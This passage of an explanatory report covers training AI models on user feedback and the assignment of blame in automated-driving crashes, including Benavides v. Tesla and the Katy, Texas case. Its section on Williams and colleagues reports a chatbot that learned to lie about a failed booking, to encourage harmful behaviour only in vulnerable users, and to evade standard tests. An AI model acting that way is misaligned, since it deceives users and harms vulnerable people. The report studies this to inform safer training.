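Users of a writing assistant have the whole draft in front of them, so they don't face a driver's time pressure, but they may fix only part of it. Misra and colleagues tested how much this matters by using language models to simulate users. Each simulated user had hidden style preferences, such as bullet points or a question-and-answer format. "Strong" users edited every draft to meet all their preferences, while "weak" users addressed only some of them each time.

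The researchers trained a small model on these edits, using 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails. They then measured how much a strong user had to change 200 new drafts. The columns below show who supplied the training edits, and the numbers are edits per 100 words.

| Training method | Summaries, strong users | Summaries, weak users | Emails, strong users | Emails, weak users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
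| None | 95 | 94 | 51 | 49 |
| Imitation | 54 | 93 | 42 | 45 |
| Preference | 108 | 83 | 34 | 34 |
| Imitation and preference together | 21 | 36 | 34 | 49 |

Imitating thorough edits almost halved the work on summaries, but imitating partial edits hardly helped. The paper's theory predicts this. Suppose that a user turns any draft into the ideal version with a probability of at least γ. Under the paper's assumptions, the edited texts are then closer to the ideal than the drafts were:

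remaining gap ≤ (1 − γ) × original gap

A model that learns to reproduce the edits perfectly closes at least 80% of the gap if γ is 0.8, but may close only 5% if γ is 0.05, however many edits the developer collects.

The preference method, which assumes only that the edit is better than the draft, handled weak users' edits better. But on summaries edited by strong users, it did worse than no training. Models trained this way tended to repeat the same text until they reached the length limit, and Misra and colleagues cut the repetition before scoring. The poor result may therefore be due more to an unstable training method than to bad corrections. Combining the two methods worked very well for summaries but made almost no difference for emails edited by weak users.

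The researchers also tried releasing several trained models at once and gradually favoring whichever one needed the fewest edits. This avoided the worst results but wasn't the best option in any of the four settings. These figures measure how well a model learned somebody's taste, not whether users' edits would make its summaries more accurate.

Real users' words can also train a model when nobody has edited anything. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the next message that a person sends. Suppose that someone asks for an email to a colleague, gets one that begins with "Hey", and asks for a more formal version. The method has the model reconsider its first answer as though it had known about that request from the start. For each word fragment, it calculates

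signal = log(probability with the later message / probability without it)

If the user's next message lowers the probability of "Hey" from 30% to 3%, the signal is log(0.1), or about −2.3, and training makes "Hey" less likely in similar emails. If the next message is an unrelated arithmetic question, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing from it. This avoids one problem with treating silence as approval, which is that a change of subject would count in the response's favor.

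The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 14,000 real conversations that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. Its score rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares answers, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions. With conversations chosen at random, the scores rose only to 50.7% and 84.5%, and the model's score on hard math and coding prompts fell slightly. These gains are small, but the data weren't on-policy, since the users had been correcting GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 rather than the model being trained.

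Training a smaller model to copy the logged answers was far worse, cutting its AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%. This was partly because older and weaker models had written some of those answers. Users had also expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

### When the judge misses the improvement

The small gains on AlpacaEval might understate what the model learned. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that language models often fail to recognize an improvement that came from a user's correction.

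In one experiment, researchers planted errors in good answers to difficult prompts. For example, they changed a database command for deleting inactive accounts so that it deleted every account. A model then revised each answer, with or without feedback about the error. The experiment involved no training, so it measures whether a model can use a correction immediately, not whether it would retain it.

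In one comparison, a small model fixed 49% of the errors without help. It fixed 60% when the feedback stated only that the answer was wrong, 66% when it named the problem, and 81% when it explained the solution. Stating only that the answer was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down conveys, provided about a third of the benefit of a full explanation. A stronger model gained less, fixing 86% of the errors by itself and 96% with an explanation.

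Corrections from real conversations also helped. The small model fixed the problem 53% of the time, up from 26%, and the stronger model 89% of the time, up from 70%. These figures are less reliable because the automatic check behind them agreed only weakly with a human's judgment. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had also removed about half of the real corrections because they wouldn't apply to everyone who asked the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the assistant should change that recipe, but the developer shouldn't train it to make every recipe vegan.

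The team then looked only at cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the revision made without feedback did not. It asked a strong judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better.

| Source of the error | Model that revised the answer | Judge preferred the fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | Small | 81% |
| Planted | Stronger | 55% |
| Real conversation | Small | 54% |
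| Real conversation | Stronger | 34% |

Without feedback, the models made more changes to tone and formatting, and the judge often favored those changes over the repair. In a related test, a model judged errors less accurately when it couldn't have fixed them itself. This makes sense, because a model that doesn't detect the missing condition in a database command won't rate an answer higher for restoring it.

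A user's correction is most useful when the model can't find the error by itself, but an automatic judge is also most likely to be wrong in those cases. A company that uses such a judge to decide whether training on feedback works could abandon a method that works. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the same problem to arise in training, which seems likely, though they didn't test it. Their results also don't justify trusting every complaint. The feedback on planted errors was accurate because the model that planted each error also wrote the feedback, whereas real users are sometimes wrong.

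### Thanks for a failed task

Users can also be polite about a failure, or unaware of it. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied what happens when a model keeps learning from such reactions. Very small models, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, did 30 tasks per simulated day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The study includes 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year.

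Most runs took place in a simulated online shop, where a model had to find and buy what a user asked for. When the model's work was judged by a judge that knew the true outcome, its score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score fell from an average of 55 on day 7 to 27 on day 14. In year-long runs where the model judged its own work and also read what the user had written, its average score peaked at 52 in the first week and ended at 5.

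Kongsilp then gave the job of judging to a separate model that read users' reactions and stayed fixed throughout. The simulated users were fairly realistic, including in their politeness. In one case, a shopper wanted loafers and the model bought nothing. The shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying" and left, and the judge gave the session full marks. Three of the five runs with this judge fell to scores of 0 to 3 after a single night, in which the model had learned from one to three such farewells. The other two runs reached 55 and 57.

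An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier judge. After two weeks, four of the five runs that used it scored between 53 and 60, close to the runs that used the true outcome. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22. Clear approval was so rare that they had trained on about two attempts a day instead of twenty. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this scarcity caused the decline. In an earlier two-week experiment, some runs that trained on even fewer attempts kept their gains to the end.

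Models may collapse more easily in the shop than they would elsewhere, because almost all they learned there was to complete a purchase. They bought something in 19% of test tasks before training and in 99% after two weeks of learning from true outcomes, but the products matched the requests no better. One bad lesson can probably undo such a simple habit more easily than a range of skills.

The models then handled customer service for an airline and a shop. The simulated customers saw only the conversation, not the database that recorded whether the agent had done what they asked. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their flights and thanked it, although it had not completed the task. The judge correctly classified such thanks as satisfaction, but 80% of the attempts it accepted had failed. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%.

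Kongsilp concludes that a developer should learn from users' verdicts only where the users could check the result. The reasoning is sound, but the experiment supports it less strongly than the drop to 4% suggests. Models that learned only from true successes also fell, from 23% to 13%. With three runs of each kind, chance could explain the gap between 4% and 13%. The clearest difference was in the airline tasks, where the models that learned from true successes ended at 35% and those that learned from reactions ended at 2%. Customer service also differs from the shop in many ways besides what the user can see. A cleaner test would use one set of tasks and show the database to only half of the customers.

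### Manipulation learned from simulated ratings

When users can't see the result, a chatbot trained on their ratings may learn to hide failures because doing so gets better ratings than admitting them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama 3 8B, a small model that is now well out of date. They repeatedly trained it to write more replies like those that simulated users gave a thumbs-up and fewer like those they gave a thumbs-down.

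In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another setting, people discussed problems such as drug use or a wish to steal, and gave better ratings if the chatbot encouraged them. It learned to do so within a few rounds, despite its earlier safety training.

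The researchers then made only 2% of the users in these therapy-like conversations vulnerable, meaning that those users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give them that encouragement and to give everyone else appropriate advice. To illustrate with invented numbers, training would favor this if responsible advice earned a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 30% of vulnerable ones, while harmful encouragement earned one from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of vulnerable ones.

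| Chatbot's behavior | Overall share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Advises everyone responsibly | 79.0% |
| Encourages only vulnerable users | 80.2% |

Targeting the vulnerable users gets the highest average approval, as long as the chatbot can recognize them from what they write. Average approval is about one percentage point higher than with responsible advice, and a developer who looks only at that average would take the gain for an ordinary small improvement.

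Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change in the chatbot that targeted 2% of users. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behavior. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often improved the results. But in the booking task, this filtering made the harmful behavior subtler. The chatbot stopped lying about the booking and began to talk people out of the trip, for instance by questioning the weather at their destination.

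Williams and colleagues built the simulated users to reward bad behavior, and they describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if some users reward bad behavior, but not how many real users would. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough to have this effect. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made a model better at convincing real people that its wrong answers were right.

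Later results are partly consistent with these findings. The needless goodbyes in Meta's experiment came from real users' heart reactions, though they were far less harmful than encouraging drug use. Kongsilp's customer-service runs resemble the booking task because customers also rewarded failures they couldn't see, but the reported result was a loss of skill rather than deception that looked deliberate. One likely reason is that Kongsilp's models copied accepted attempts, while Williams's chatbot also learned from replies that users disliked, such as honest reports of an error.

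Ratings may not be the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites conflicting evidence on whether models are already sycophantic before any training on feedback. A developer who finds sycophancy after training on ratings therefore has to compare the model with a version from before that training before concluding that the ratings caused it.

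### The conditions that made corrections useful

The experiments use different tasks and measures, so their gains can't be ranked against each other. But several changed one condition while keeping the task the same.

| Condition | Better result | Worse result |
|---|---|---|
| Moment that the lesson starts from | Before the takeover (Zhou and colleagues) | At the takeover |
| Thoroughness of edits to summaries, with imitation | All preferences met (Misra and colleagues) | Some preferences met |
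| Content of the feedback | An explanation of the fix (Don-Yehiya and colleagues) | Only that the answer is wrong |
| Choice of conversations | Those with signs of feedback (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | A random sample |

In each row, the better result came from data that contained more information about what the model should have done. Some of that information has to come from users, who can write an explanation or finish an edit. The rest depends on how the developer processes the record. For example, Ren's team got better results from the same takeovers by revising the paths than by copying them.

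Stricter selection also leaves less data to train on, however. Kongsilp's improved judge rejected most misleading reactions, but it kept only 59% of plain acceptances, compared with 70% for the earlier version, and its models had little left to learn from. A company with millions of users can discard most reactions and still have enough data, but a model that learns from one person on a phone can't. It may need other evidence, such as whether the customer later returns the product.

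Adding more users won't help if they can't see the result, so the developer has to check the database or audit a random sample of the agent's work. Driving experiments likewise need to test retrained models on randomly chosen miles, as well as on scenes where someone took over the driving.

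## Crash investigations, court rulings and experiments on blame

If a driver supervising an automated car misses an error and the car hits someone, investigators and courts have to decide how much to blame the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, describes one way they can get this wrong. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system and harms its operator. Elish writes that operators can end up in this position by accident or because someone intended it.

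Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. After ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched off and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had hardly practiced. She argues that accounts centered on human error hide how the systems' design contributed.

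Case studies of famous accidents can show that this happens, but not how often. Applying the idea to a new case requires showing that the person had little real control and received more blame than that control justified. The second is harder to show because it requires judging how much blame would have been fair.

The 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, fits the idea only partly. More than five seconds before impact, the car's software detected a woman crossing the road, but it never recognized her as a pedestrian. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. The NTSB also criticized Uber for failing to guard against automation complacency. Only the driver was criminally punished, but she could have prevented the crash by watching the road, as her job required.

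### How people divide blame in experiments

For *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A human and a machine shared control, with one as the main driver and the other able to override it. In some stories only one made a mistake. For example, the car was about to avoid the pedestrian, but the human overrode it and caused the crash. In others both did, as when the car failed to avoid the pedestrian and the human failed to step in.

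When only the human or only the machine had made a mistake, participants put more blame on whichever had made it. When both had made mistakes, participants put less blame on the machine. This second situation matters most for supervised products, where the system errs and the user doesn't correct it.

This finding alone doesn't show that participants were unfair to the human. They might have thought that failing to save a pedestrian is worse when a person does it, because a person understands what is at stake. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers, Siebert and colleagues, 2022) came closer to Elish's claim by testing whether people take into account that automation makes it harder for a driver to react in time. Participants recognized that the driver was less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver most.

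Those participants' judgments may also be defensible, because a driver who can't react in the last second may still be responsible for switching the system on or for looking away a minute earlier. Both experiments also used short written stories that included what had gone wrong, whereas real jurors hear weeks of disputed evidence about both the product and the driver, and their verdict costs somebody money.

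Awad and colleagues worried that juries would blame manufacturers too little, and suggested that federal rules might be needed instead. A Miami jury has since decided such a case.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it, killing her and seriously injuring him.

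The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out what the two sides agreed on before the trial. Much of it counts against McGee:

- He had his foot on the accelerator. Autopilot limited itself to 45 miles an hour on that road, and he had overridden the limit.
- About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake while he did this.
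- He would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, which takes 11 seconds at that speed.
- He accepted that stopping at the sign was his job and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash.

Other facts count against Tesla. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it didn't sound an alarm or brake. According to the owner's manual, Autopilot's steering was intended only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on a two-lane country road. In three months of ownership, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again. He had already received one strikeout on the final drive. Tesla's system recorded all this, but the company didn't train him or significantly restrict his use of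 Autopilot.

McGee's expectations of the car were less clear. He testified that he thought it would stop for a parked car but knew it wouldn't stop at signs. The court found no evidence that he had seen a video in which Tesla claimed that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee was not a defendant, because he had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla owes only its share of the compensatory damages, which pay for the harm done, but all of the punitive damages. The awards in the table come from Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), except the full amount for the estate, which is calculated from Tesla's share.

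| | Full amount | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides's estate | about $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | about $329 million | $242.6 million |

The jury's split matches the direction of Awad's results, but it doesn't show that the jurors were biased. McGee had far more control than the driver in Beckers's title, who couldn't reasonably avoid the crash. McGee was speeding with his foot on the accelerator and had 11 seconds to look up. He was at most a weak example of a moral crumple zone, because he didn't absorb all the blame and the carmaker still faced one of the largest penalties in a case about driver assistance.

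Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief in July asking the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's compensatory share, about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

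### The house in Katy

On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed through the front of a house, killing Martha Avila, who was 76. The driver told the authorities that the car had been driving itself.

He had been making deliveries for DoorDash. According to court documents described in ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), he said he had "passed out" and last remembered traveling on Highway 6 in self-driving mode. He had no history of seizures. Tests found no alcohol or street drugs and no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack.

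Tesla disputed his account within days. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its self-driving work, wrote on X that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, reached 73 miles an hour and kept the pedal down after the crash (The Straits Times, *Tesla crash under investigation in US*, 2026). Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on July 1.

Two weeks later, the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) supported the central part of Tesla's statement. Data from the car showed that the driver had engaged FSD and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was going more than 70 miles an hour on a street with a limit of 30. The street ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right, but security footage showed the car going straight on.

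NTSB described these findings as preliminary and was still investigating every aspect of the crash, including its probable cause. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* went further, summarizing NTSB as saying that the driver, not FSD, had caused the crash. NTSB had reported that the driver pressed the pedal, which makes it much less likely that FSD chose the speed, but it had not yet said why the driver pressed it or whether anything about the car contributed.

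The driver's account and the pedal data can also both be true. A person who faints with a foot on the accelerator may press it to the floor. FSD could have been on until then, and the driver would remember nothing after fainting. Elon Musk wrote that the account made no sense because FSD drives slowly through neighborhoods, but that only rules out FSD controlling the speed.

### One pedal press, several explanations

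Pressing the accelerator in a car that is driving itself is often a mild correction. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) interviewed 17 FSD users in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*. One pressed the accelerator when the car hesitated at junctions, and another did so at stop signs. Both wanted to hurry the car along rather than take over.

At least three explanations fit a pedal held to the floor in Katy.

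| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| He wanted the car to go faster | He had searched for phrases such as "Tesla FSD too timid" | Few people would want to accelerate fully toward a house |
| He meant to brake but pressed the wrong pedal | The pedal stayed down even after the impact | He didn't report trying to brake |
| He was unconscious | His own statement | Medical tests found no seizure, stroke or heart attack |

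The evidence against the driver having fainted or pressed the wrong pedal is not decisive. People sometimes faint without a cause that a hospital can find afterward, and a driver who first hurries the car can then panic and press the wrong pedal. The steering is also unclear. According to ABC7 Chicago, the court documents state that the car was supposed to turn left and that the steering wheel turned right, but the NTSB reports that traffic at the final junction had to turn right. The documents may refer to an earlier junction. Investigators need to settle this, because the planned route would show what FSD was about to do when the driver pressed the pedal.

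The log records the pedal's position and the time, which would be the same under all three explanations. Video of the driver or further medical evidence might distinguish them. The difference matters a great deal for blame, since deliberately speeding through a neighborhood is reckless and fainting usually isn't. It also matters for training, because a developer who treated every press of the accelerator as a preference for faster driving would be wrong under two of the three explanations.

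An override can also both correct the system and help cause a crash. McGee pressed the accelerator because he wanted to go faster than 45, and the extra speed contributed to the crash. The fact that a driver overrode the system therefore doesn't settle who caused the harm. If the override was a mistake, investigators would still have to ask whether the car should have obeyed it. Most drivers need to be able to overrule the software, sometimes by accelerating hard, but a car with cameras could in principle check whether the driver really means to accelerate fully toward a brick wall.

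### Which crashes count

Regulators and companies that count crashes have to decide how to treat one that happens just after the system switches off. In Key Largo, Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the collision, for no recorded reason. At 62 miles an hour, McGee was then about 150 feet from the point of impact. A count limited to crashes in which the system was on at impact would have left this one out.

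The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, requires companies to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. In its published safety statistics, Tesla has counted a crash if the system was active within five seconds of impact. The last two rows of the table are invented examples.

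| System switched off | Counted with 5 seconds | Counted with 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.65 seconds before impact (Key Largo) | Yes | Yes |
| 12 seconds before impact | No | Yes |
| 40 seconds before impact | No | No |

A five-second window is long enough to prevent the crudest manipulation, in which a system switches off just before every crash and gets a clean record. It also covers most of the time that danger kept growing after the takeovers in ADAS-TO. But it would miss a case where the car drifts into the wrong lane, the driver takes over, and a chain of evasive moves ends in a collision 12 seconds later. A 30-second window would include that crash, along with some that had nothing to do with the system. Figures based on different windows aren't comparable, though neither window is wrong.

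Pressing the accelerator creates a further problem because it overrides FSD without necessarily switching it off. Court documents describe about six seconds of acceleration in Katy. The crash would count if a company treated FSD as still engaged, but could fall just outside a five-second window if the company treated FSD as off from the first press. NHTSA seems aware of the difficulty. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it told Tesla to report miles separately for FSD engaged, not engaged, suspended and unknown.

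The kind of crash counted matters even more than the window. Carscoops, in *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*, describes a Reuters finding that Tesla had compared FSD crashes in which airbags deployed with all US crashes, including minor ones. That comparison would favor FSD even if it were no safer than a human driver. Tesla now says its national baseline consists of crashes after which at least one vehicle was towed. This is a closer match, though a car can need a tow even if its airbags didn't deploy. Airbag deployment is also a poor measure of harm to people outside the car, because hitting a pedestrian may not trigger it.

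### Who can see the evidence

NHTSA receives the full crash reports, but the public versions have often omitted the written descriptions of what happened because Tesla has asked the agency to withhold them as confidential business information. Without those descriptions, outsiders can count crashes but can't tell whether the driver took over to try to avoid the crash or caused it by pressing the wrong pedal.

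Tesla can also choose to release data itself. Elluswamy published the Katy driver's pedal position within four days, when it helped the company's case. His statement was accurate as far as NTSB has been able to check. But Avila's family, who are suing both Tesla and the driver, couldn't have looked up the same data if it had hurt Tesla's case. Their lawyer told ABC News that Tesla has a system that sends data to its servers in a collision (*Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman*, 2026).

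Covering Katy News' *NTSB confirms Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving* calls the NTSB's confirmation independent. The NTSB is independent of Tesla, but its pedal reading came from the same car's electronics, and both Tesla and the sheriff's office are parties to the investigation. The security footage is a separate source, but it shows only the car's path. Local investigators also downloaded the car's data and searched the driver's phone with his consent.

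In the Benavides case, the two sides fought over missing crash data. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that the court had already rejected the claim that the company withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. Electrek reports that two months later the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. A person blamed for a crash may need an independent expert's help to show what the car detected, since the company that made the car usually understands its records best.

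### NHTSA's investigations of Full Self-Driving

NHTSA has two broader investigations of FSD. One, which it escalated in March 2026, covers 3.2 million vehicles and concerns whether the system fails to detect poor visibility or warn drivers about it. The other began in October 2025 and concerns traffic violations, such as running red lights and entering the wrong lane. Condon (2026) reports in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* that the traffic investigation started with 58 incidents, including more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries.

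By December 2025, the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports that might involve such violations. Some may describe the same incident. The agency also asked Tesla for total miles driven with FSD, which it would need to calculate a rate.

For every crash, NHTSA asks Tesla for a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline should cover what FSD detected and planned to do, whether it displayed its plan to the driver, whether it classified the driver as attentive, and what the driver did. This 30-second period is for reconstructing events and is separate from the rule for counting crashes. NHTSA also asks Tesla to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time.

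Whether a driver was a moral crumple zone depends on whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time. If FSD signals a left turn and then suddenly drives straight into oncoming traffic, an attentive driver may have no time to stop it, and blaming the driver would mean blaming them for the limits of human reaction time. If the car rolls slowly toward a red light for six seconds, an attentive driver could brake. Tesla has an obvious interest in telling NHTSA that the driver could have intervened, so the agency also requires it to hand over the logs and video.

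### The driver's responsibility and the manufacturer's

Tesla argued in Benavides that McGee alone caused the crash. It said that it had warned him in the manual and on the screen, that he could brake at any time, and that he was overriding the car's speed limit. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber and three other business groups add that drivers don't need a warning that distracted driving is dangerous. They also argue that manufacturers will stop offering safety features if juries punish them for not adding more.

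This argument has considerable merit. Distracted drivers in ordinary cars ran that stop sign too, and one of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that she couldn't know whether McGee would have left his phone alone without Autopilot. If drivers had no responsibility for what happened while driver assistance was on, some would take even less care. A warning also gives people information they can act on, even if many don't.

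The plaintiffs proposed three changes that might have prevented the crash: restricting Autopilot to suitable roads, using a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Tesla replied that no car in 2019 had all three. That reply depends largely on requiring all three together, because General Motors had been selling Super Cruise, which had a driver-facing camera and worked only on mapped highways, since 2017. Braking for obstacles outside the lane is harder to justify because, as the Chamber noted in its brief, it could make a car brake for things that aren't in its way and possibly be hit from behind.

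The strongest reason to hold the manufacturer responsible is that it can foresee that drivers will stop paying attention. Decades of experiments show that people monitor reliable automation poorly, and the IIHS studies found that drivers learned to satisfy the car's warnings without watching the road. Tesla recalled two million vehicles in 2023 to make Autopilot better at keeping drivers attentive, so it could do at least something to reduce the problem.

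Much of the disagreement depends on which period one considers. Both sides in Benavides agreed that McGee was in a better position than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds. Over the previous three months, Tesla was in a better position to notice that one customer had accumulated 23 strikeouts and kept switching the system back on. A judgment based only on the last five seconds will nearly always go against the driver, because driver assistance is designed to leave the driver in charge then.

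Responsibility also affects what companies build. Suppose a better attention monitor costs $60 per car and prevents an average of $100 of harm. If drivers bear all the liability, the manufacturer saves nothing in damages by installing it. If the manufacturer pays 33% of the damages, it saves $33, which is less than the monitor costs. It would have to pay at least 60% for lower damages alone to cover the cost. Punitive damages, regulation and worried customers can give it further reason to install the monitor. An award of $200 million on top of $42.6 million is hard to predict, and Tesla objects that unpredictable punishments could also discourage features that save lives.

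### What drivers think they have agreed to

Mukherjee and colleagues interviewed 17 drivers between March and July 2024. All had used FSD for at least six months, and 15 used it for at least 90% of their driving. Several said Tesla had given them no systematic instruction and that they had learned from YouTube, from relatives or by trying things out.

One participant said, "You are the only person responsible for your safety," and thought that no company or government would be liable. The same person asked why people need a license to drive a car but not to teach an AI to drive one. This was one person's view, and the Benavides verdict a year later showed that it was too pessimistic about companies' liability. But it suggests that a careful user may accept responsibility mainly because nobody else seems to.

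One person described supervision as babysitting. Another said it was like having two sets of drivers, because he had to watch both the traffic and the car. He also said he had fallen asleep on the highway and almost missed a few seconds. He clearly understood his job but still failed to do it. Consent to supervise is worth less if the person giving it can't reliably supervise.

Like Nordhoff's interviewees, these were mostly enthusiasts, who may be more willing than other owners to accept responsibility for a product they like. People who had tried FSD and given it up weren't eligible.

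Even if the driver consented fully, that consent would not cover anyone else. Neither Avila, who was inside a house, nor Benavides had agreed to any terms of use.

### Responsibility for text and code

Developers of chatbots and coding assistants use contracts to assign responsibility to users more directly. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 make users responsible for their content and require them to check output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. GitHub's terms for Copilot have also given users all responsibility for their code, including any Copilot suggestions they put in it.

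This seems fairer for code than for driving, because a programmer can run tests, ask a colleague and take days to decide, while a driver may have only a second to react. But more time doesn't help people who can't recognize the error. Someone who uses a coding agent because they can't program has agreed to review work they don't understand. A chatbot user who asks about a medical symptom is in much the same position.

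Companies sometimes accept part of the risk. Since 2023, Microsoft has promised to defend business customers of its Copilot products against certain copyright claims over the products' output. But a company can estimate and insure copyright risk, and the promise doesn't cover a bug that deletes a customer's records.

Evidence that blame shifts unfairly to users outside driving is thin. There are several legal disputes, but they point in different directions.

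- In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined lawyers $5,000 after they submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They could easily have looked the cases up, so they don't fit Elish's definition.
- In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The airline had argued, among other things, that the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why the customer should have had to check.
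- In 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. The company replied that his misuse of ChatGPT, in breach of its terms, had contributed to his death. This is a clear attempt to place responsibility on a user, but it is an argument in a lawsuit and not a finding.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports the best experiment outside driving. It asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose patient had been harmed after an AI system gave treatment advice. Participants judged doctors who accepted advice to provide standard care more leniently than those who rejected it. Following AI advice can thus protect a doctor from blame, at least when the advice matches what most doctors would do anyway. The participants weren't judging a programmer who missed a flaw in an agent's code, and they might judge one differently.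 Experiments like Awad's could test this quite cheaply.

### Laws that move liability to the maker

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a driver doesn't have to supervise a car that the government has authorized to drive itself. While the self-driving feature is on, the driver can't be prosecuted for how the car drives, and a company is responsible instead. The driver must still take over if the car alerts them with enough notice. This protection doesn't cover someone using a Level 2 system such as FSD. The Act also restricts marketing that could make people think an unauthorized car drives itself.

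The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, and the maker can't exclude this liability by contract or reduce it because a third party also contributed to the injury. Under a rule like that, Angulo could have claimed the full $70 million in compensation from Tesla if he had proved that a defect in the car helped cause his injuries. It would then have been up to Tesla, rather than Angulo, to recover McGee's share.

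The Directive has gaps that matter for chatbots and coding assistants. It covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses or damage to property used only for business. A company that loses money because an agent wrote insecure code would therefore have to rely on its contract, which may well make the company itself responsible.

Courts applying the Directive can order a maker to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses. This could indirectly help a driver accused of ignoring a warning, because the victim's lawyers would be more likely to find out whether the car gave one.

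## Contracts, consent and the question of pay

The contracts that make users responsible for output also determine what a company may do with their corrections. Tesla, GitHub, Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic all reserve the right to train on some of what their customers do, but they don't all ask permission first.

### What the terms allow

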